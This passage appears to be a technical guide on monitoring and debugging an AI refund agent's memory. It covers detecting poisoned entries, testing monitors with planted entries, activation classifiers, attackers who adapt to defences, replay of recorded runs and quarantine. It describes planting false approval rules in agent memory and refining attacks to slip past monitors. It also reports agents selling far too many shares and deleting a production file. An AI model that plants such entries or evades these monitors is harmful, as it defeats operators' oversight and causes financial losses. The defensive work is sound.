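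A changed action shows that the entry influenced the agent, not that the entry is false. Removing the genuine rule, entry A, would also change the agent's actions, so a person still has to judge the entry. The shop should keep the other retrieved entries fixed during the test. If the software searches again after the removal, another entry will fill the gap and the comparison will mix two changes. The shop should also run each version several times. Testing twenty suspect entries on ten queries each, with and without the entry, takes 800 runs even at two runs per version, so paired runs suit a short list of suspects better than a search of the whole memory.

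### Known test entries

A poisoning monitor that never raises an alarm may be working well or may be broken. The shop can find out by planting test entries through every route an attacker could use, checking which monitors flag them, and then removing them. Entries planted in the live system should be harmless, such as a note about the colour of an invented product that no customer will ask about. Some entries should be phrased as instructions and others as plain facts, since detectors are much better at catching instructions.

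On an isolated copy of its systems, where no refund reaches a customer, the shop can use a false rule such as P.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 random probes | No change |
| Language model judge at writing time | Admits P as an ordinary fact |
| Provenance rule | Flags an approval rule from a customer's message |
| Retrieval pattern | Normal |
| 60 probes on refunds above the limit | Three retrieve P |
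| Paired runs on those three queries | Approves 11 of 12 times with P, 0 of 12 without |

*Invented results.*

A monitor that catches all of 20 independent test entries could still miss up to 14% of entries, at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to entries like the ones in the test. The public cases from Gao and colleagues would add variety to the tests on the isolated copy. As with hidden probe queries, whoever maintains the monitors shouldn't know which test entries are in use.

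### Classifiers on model activations

Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Text meant to plant a memory may produce a recognisable pattern in them, even if its wording looks harmless. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish documents containing such an attack from clean ones. Using the activations of one layer, the best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99 across six models. Some classifiers exceeded 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents.

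A classifier with an AUC near 1 can still miss many attacks or raise many false alarms. If the scores of clean and attacked documents follow normal distributions with equal spread, a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 catches 50% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.99 catches about 83%. The attacks in these tests also used a reusable template, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise it.

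A classifier trained on one model doesn't work directly on another. When Pulipaka and colleagues moved classifiers between models using only a shared reduction of the activations, the AUC fell to 0.48–0.54, about the same as guessing. First aligning the two models' activations, with the same kind of rotation that can translate between embedding models, raised it to 0.74–0.85. Classifiers trained on the target model scored 0.77–0.88 in that comparison. The attack therefore seems to leave a partly similar pattern in different models, but an operator who replaces the language model has to retrain or realign the classifier and test it again.

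The method needs access to the model's internal values while the model is reading the document, and companies that host models rarely provide that access. The shop could run documents through a separate open model instead, but the refund agent's own model might react differently to the text.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, so they show the defences at their best. Torres and colleagues say they did not test AM-Sentry against attackers who adapt to it.

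Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions, refined by an automatic method, that told assistants not to form memories from outside documents. On Kimi-K2.6, the instructions cut the share of successful memory insertions from 95% to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% once the attack could adapt to them. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both the original and the adapted attack failed every time. The instructions interfered little with normal use, since all the models still saved memories when users asked for them directly. Because a defence that holds on one model can fail on another, an operator has to repeat the test after changing models.

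Attackers can also adapt to the memory system. Yang and colleagues let a language model revise the planted text using feedback from trial runs. When all the tasks in a series came from one field, this raised the share of later tasks affected from 15.3% to 46.3% with Letta, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% with Graphiti.

The shop should therefore have people who know how its monitors work try to get past them, and should record those results separately from the results for ordinary attacks. It should keep some of its aimed probes secret and change their wording, because an attacker who knows the probes can plant an entry that none of them retrieves. The shop shouldn't rely on detection alone to prevent the largest losses. If ordinary software blocks every refund over $200 until a supervisor approves it, and reads that limit from the policy system, not from the agent's memory, no planted entry can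 remove the requirement.

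## Tracing an alarm to its cause and responding

Suppose the shop has removed entry B, and the refund agent passes all its weekly tests on day 0. On day 7 it fails one by approving a $300 refund without a supervisor. The shop should immediately send every large refund to a supervisor, so that the agent can't wrongly approve another one while the shop investigates. The shop can then confirm the alarm, find the first affected decision, list what changed before it, and test each change.

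### From the alarm to a list of suspects

To confirm the alarm, the shop runs the failing case ten times on the current snapshot and ten times on the one from day 0. The agent approves the refund in nine runs on the current snapshot and in none on the old one, which is very unlikely to be chance. A difference of one approval to none would be inconclusive, because an agent that approves 10% of the time has a 35% chance of approving none in ten runs. For the same reason, failing to reproduce an error doesn't show that the alarm was false, especially if the log shows a real payment.

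The problem often starts before the alarm. The shop searches its decision log for the earliest large refund in which the agent received something other than entry A, and finds a payment on day 5. Changes made after that payment can't have caused it. Someone also has to review every similar payment since then.

The shop then compares the versions in the day 5 record with those from day 0. It switched to the new embedding model on day 2, after testing it on a copy of the memory from day 0. The agent had also written 90 entries. It wrote one of them, entry N, on day 4, after a supervisor approved a refund: "Customer asked for a $300 refund and received it."

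The log shows that the agent received N on day 5. Without that record, the shop could find the cause by adding back half of the 90 entries, repeating the search, and continuing to halve the group that contains the cause. This takes at most seven searches, but works only if a single entry is responsible and its effect persists once it appears.

### Swapping components

The shop now has two suspects, the embedding model and the corpus. It tests all four combinations, with ten runs of each.

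| | Old corpus, without N | New corpus, with N |
|---|---|---|
| Old embedding model | A 0.82; 0 of 10 approve | A 0.82, N 0.78; 0 of 10 approve |
| New embedding model | A 0.77; 0 of 10 approve | N 0.84, A 0.77; 9 of 10 approve |

*Invented results. The agent receives only the top entry.*

Neither change alters the action by itself. If $r$ is the share of runs that approve, with the first subscript for the model and the second for the corpus (0 for old, 1 for new), the interaction is

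$$r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00} = 0.9 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 0.9.$$

Testing only three of the combinations would be misleading. If the shop started from the old snapshot and made one change at a time, neither change would reproduce the problem, so it would rule out both. Undoing either change from the new snapshot would fix the problem, and the shop might blame whichever one it undid first. The earlier upgrade was simpler because B was in the memory before and after it, so changing the model was enough to change the action.

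For the mixed combinations, the shop has to embed the old corpus with the new model and the new corpus with the old model. It can start with four searches to see what the agent would receive, and run the agent only to confirm the result.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional component, so four changed components have 16. *MemTrial* (2026), which studies memory in agents that manage investments, estimates the effects of four factors from half of the combinations, using a fractional factorial design. In the usual eight-run version, an interaction between the embedding model and the corpus cannot be distinguished from one between the other two components. The shop could use the eight runs to narrow its list to two components, then test all four combinations of those two.

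### Replaying a recorded run

Sending the day 5 request again may not reproduce the failure. If the order is now marked as refunded, the agent will refuse for an unrelated reason. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, point out that tools read data that has since changed and that retries can alter the number of steps. A language model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random choice.

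A tool published in September 2026 records the input and output each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. In full replay, every step returns its recorded output. In cut-point replay, the developer runs some steps live with new code and uses recorded outputs for the rest, which makes it possible to test a proposed fix against a past failure.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures. In one, the agent took a refund amount from the order number. In another, it sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000 worth. The others involved an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. For all six, the cut-point test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. A test that took every step from the record failed on both, because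 the corrected tool never ran.

Full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. But simple code replaced the language model in every case, so the result shows that playback works, not how often a live model would repeat a failure. Each agent took only three steps, and Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, fixes and tests themselves.

A test built from a recorded failure also covers only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and their tests caught 51. None of the others let the recorded unsafe action through, but no test built from those recordings could detect 110 of them. In the refund case, a test with a $300 request would still pass if someone wrongly raised the limit from $200 to $250. The shop should add test requests just above and just below the limit.

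For an agent with a memory, the choice of live steps depends on what the shop wants to know.

| Question | Taken from the record | Run live |
|---|---|---|
| Does the surrounding software handle the results correctly? | Every search, model call and tool result | The code between them |
| Has the language model or its host changed? | Everything up to and including the retrieved text | The model call and everything after it |
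| Has retrieval changed? | Everything before the search | The search and everything after it |

In the last two rows, every later step has to run live too, because Chronicle matches recorded outputs to steps by name and order. If a live search returned a different rule but the next model call was replayed from the record, the agent would seem to make its old decision regardless of the rule. As in the behaviour tests, live tools have to run on a copy of the shop's systems.

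Replay depends on what the shop stored at the time, and hashes alone aren't enough. To repeat a model call, it needs the full text of the request, the model version and the settings. To avoid calling a tool again, it needs the tool's complete output. To repeat a search, it needs the history of writes, the retrieval policy, the entries' access times, the clock time, and either the old embedding model or the stored vectors. It should also keep a copy of the index, because an approximate index rebuilt from the same entries can link them differently. In Chronicle, recording took about 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per step, but a copy of the memory and index takes far more space.

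The record must also cover everything that can vary between runs. Chawla and Koul caution that a step reading a clock or database may not replay faithfully, and that an unmarked step runs live without warning.

### Removing an entry and rerunning

If the shop's policy delivered five entries instead of one, the shop would also have to find out which ones mattered. It could use the log to rule out most of the memory, because an entry that no search returned can't have affected the run. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Hindsight Memory-PRM* while training a model to manage a memory of long conversations. When they deleted the 74.6% of entries that no search had returned, accuracy on questions changed by 0.1 percentage points. Deleting the 7.2% that the answering model had cited lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

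The citations helped narrow the search for the cause. They included every entry whose deletion changed an answer, although deleting about a third of the cited entries made no difference. They were more accurate than one would expect from an agent's own account of what it used, probably because the software required a minimal list of entries and checked it against the search results.

Jia and colleagues then removed one cited entry at a time, searched again and had the model answer again. The answer changed from right to wrong in 68% of cases. They attribute most of the other 32% to duplicates or near-duplicates elsewhere in the memory.

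They had written the questions to make this test work, checking that one conversation turn supported the answer and that the others didn't. With that turn removed, the model answered 98.7% of these questions incorrectly, compared with 5.2% of ordinary questions. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from errors by the judging model. If $\varepsilon$ is the judge's error rate and $\delta$ the effect of removing an entry, the number of repetitions needed is about

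$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta^2},$$

which gives about 340 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.039$. The two values of 1.645 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. In the refund case, removing N lowers the approval rate by 0.9, so a few runs are enough.

The paired runs for suspected poisoning keep the other entries fixed to isolate one entry's effect. Searching again, as Jia and colleagues did, instead shows whether deleting the entry would solve the problem.

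### Shapley values for several entries

Suppose the agent has written a second note, N2, that reports the same refund in other words. Either note is enough to make it approve, so removing one at a time would not change the decision, and neither would be identified as a cause. The same happens with a planted entry and its copy. The shop can find the cause by testing every combination of removals.

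| Notes delivered | If either note is enough | If the agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Escalate | Escalate |
| N | Approve | Escalate |
| N2 | Approve | Escalate |
| Both | Approve | Approve |

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, turns such results into one score per entry. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemLens*, use it to decide which memories are worth keeping. For entry $i$ in a set $M$ of entries, it is

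$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|M|-|S|-1)!}{|M|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the result when the agent receives the entries in $S$. This is the average change from adding entry $i$, over all the orders in which the shop could add the entries one by one. Let $v$ be 1 for approving and 0 for escalating. If either note is enough, the one that arrives first makes the difference, and N arrives first in half of the orders. Its value is

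$$\phi_N = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

N2 also scores one half, so the method identifies both notes. But each note would also score one half if the problem occurred only when both were present, and in that case removing either one would solve it. The shop should keep the results for each combination of notes, because the scores don't show how many entries it has to remove.

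Ten entries have 1,024 combinations. Wei and colleagues use sampling to reduce the computation, which is then proportional to the number of entries times a budget of 20 to 100. For ten entries, a budget of 100 saves almost nothing. *MemLens* describes a demonstration system and doesn't report how accurate its scores are. It also measures the effect on a small stand-in model, which might use an entry differently from the agent. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) instead uses the same model that later answers the questions. It runs the model once on each sampled set of rules and calculates every rule's contribution from the successes and failures.

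The shop can't get these values from its ordinary log. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes that a deployed agent has results only for the combinations that occurred. If N and N2 always arrive together, the log can't separate their effects, however much data it holds.

### Randomised exposure

Removal also can't show that the search missed an entry, because deleting an entry that was never returned changes nothing and makes it look worthless. If the agent approves a refund because the search failed to return A, the shop has to insert A and see whether the agent escalates. Such misses are common. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) found that ordinary search never returned 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in one benchmark of long conversations and 67% in another.

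One method reserves some places in the model's input for entries chosen at random with known probabilities. It gives each entry in a chosen pool almost the same number of appearances. With 90 runs, two reserved places per run and a pool of 32 entries, each entry appears five or six times. With independent draws, about a third of the entries would appear fewer than five times.

The estimated effect of an entry is the average result in the $n$ runs that included it minus the average in the other $T - n$:

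$$\hat{U} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{with}} Y_t - \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{\text{without}} Y_t$$

Suppose $Y_t$ is 1 when the agent wrongly approves a refund. If it does so in 5 of 6 runs with an entry and 4 of 84 without it, the estimate is $5/6 - 4/84 \approx 0.79$. Because the software chose the entries at random, the difference can't be due to the entry appearing mainly with difficult requests. However, the margin of error is wide because only six runs included the entry.

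In the experiments, these estimates separated needed memories from others with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.54 when the software removed entries at random. On the other benchmark, a separate estimate for each question scored 0.78, while one average per memory scored 0.58. Most memories mattered for only a few questions, so the shop should test an entry on the kind of request that went wrong.

The method isn't practical for a whole memory. Testing each of 6,000 entries in six runs, with two entries per run, would take 18,000 runs. Behnam and Wang tested three practical rules for choosing a smaller pool, and all three missed nearly every entry that mattered. Random entries can also make live answers worse, so the shop should run this test on a copy of its systems.

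Inserting one entry at a time can also fail when a question requires several memories. On such questions, about 20% of answers were correct until the model had all the required memories, and then 73% were.

### Tracing a bad output back to its source

An entry that caused a bad decision may come from an earlier mistake. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records every operation of a memory system, such as extracting a fact or running a search, and links each operation's inputs to its outputs. A language model then follows these links or searches the recorded operations to find the earliest faulty one whose correction would have led to the right answer if everything after it had worked.

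Deng and colleagues tested this on 160 failed answers for which people had identified the faulty operation. With GPT-5.4, the search version found that operation in 46.25% of cases, compared with 18.75% when the model received the whole log at once. Its accuracy was 87.5% for a simple retrieval system but 35% for EverMemOS, a more elaborate one. The method requires the correct answer to each question and assumes a single decisive fault. The refund case doesn't fit that assumption, because N was a true note and the new embedding model worked as intended.

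Tracing a planted passage also starts with the reported bad output. The shop looks up the text the agent received in that run, removes entries to find the one that caused the output, and follows that entry's recorded source to the conversation or document it came from. Several reports make the search easier. For example, an entry the agent received before all six wrong approvals but before only 3 of 200 correct decisions on similar requests is a likely cause.

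In a long run, the shop also has to find the step at which the entry took effect. Chen and colleagues did this by comparing their paired web runs, an approach they call Entry–Propagation–Recovery. They looked for the first action that differed, then checked whether the difference continued and whether the agent returned to its original course. On two models, at least 86% of runs with a memory had diverged by step 14. Of those that diverged after wrong advice, only 7% to 15% returned to the original course, compared with 27% to 42% after helpful advice. The first difference is therefore a good place to start tracing the error.

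### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | Response | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The index lost an entry | Restore the last good index, then add the writes and deletions made since | A search finds every entry |
| A score threshold no longer fits | Choose a new one on labelled probes | Hidden probes pass too |
| An entry is out of date | Refresh it, or mark it as superseded | Notes based on it, and questions about the past |
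| Someone planted an entry | Quarantine it and everything derived from it | Repeated runs, and past payments |
| The host changed the language model | Use a fixed version if there is one | The full release test |
| The change is an improvement | Accept it and record a new baseline | A person has reviewed the changed cases |

Entry N fits none of these rows. Going back to the old embedding model would correct the $300 refund, but it would undo improvements elsewhere and leave N in memory, where the next upgrade could cause it to be retrieved again. Deleting N would help only until the agent wrote a similar note. The better fix is to have the agent take approval rules only from the policy document and keep N as a record of a past case.

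Adding a general warning to every memory can make helpful memories less useful. In a test by Chen and colleagues, telling one model to verify its memories before acting reduced the harm from wrong ones by 17.2 percentage points, but also reduced the gain from helpful ones by 11.0 points.

If an entry was planted, the quarantine has to include its descendants. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how one stored procedure can shape the ones an agent learns later, and how later updates can renew planted text. Suppose 12 runs received entry P and wrote 9 new entries. Other runs received those 9 and wrote 14 more, which no run has received yet. The shop would quarantine P and all 23 descendants, then release any that a person finds harmless. If P has spread through much of the memory, it may be easier to restore a copy from before P arrived, then review later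 entries and add them back.

Quarantined entries must be excluded from every search. Ranking them lower isn't enough, because a low-ranked entry can still reach the agent when nothing better matches. PACMI only lowers the rank of superseded facts. Wang and colleagues also programmed a stricter state that excludes an entry from retrieval, but their benchmark didn't test it.

After any fix, the shop reruns the failed case and the rest of its tests, because the fix itself changes the snapshot. It then adds the failed case to its permanent tests.

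### Resetting the baseline

When reviewers decide that a change is an improvement, the shop needs to replace the old baseline, or comparisons with it will keep raising alarms. But replacing the baseline too often can hide a slow decline. Suppose the agent keeps adding notes about past refunds, and A's lead over the best-matching note shrinks by 0.005 a week. The shop raises an alarm if the lead falls more than 0.02 below the baseline. If it resets the baseline every week, this decline will never trigger the alarm.

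| Week | A's lead | Fall since last week | Fall since week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | | |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.025 (alarm) |
| 9 | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

*Invented values.*

If the shop resets the baseline every week, this alarm never goes off, and by week 9 the agent receives a note instead of the rule. If it keeps the baseline from week 0, it has four weeks' warning. Small changes to answers can also add up unnoticed. If each of 20 releases changes a random 3% of answers and none change back, 46% will differ from the originals, although no release exceeded a 5% limit.

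The shop should therefore reset the baseline only for cases that someone has reviewed, record who approved each change and why, and keep an older baseline for comparison. Accepting a better answer about delivery times doesn't justify replacing the baseline for refunds. Rules such as "a refund over the limit needs a supervisor" shouldn't come from a baseline, and should change only when the shop's policy does.

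Before a provider retires the old snapshot's embedding model, the shop should run the old and new snapshots side by side and save the results, including repeated runs. After that, it can still compare new answers with the saved ones, but it can't rerun the old snapshot to check whether a difference is noise.
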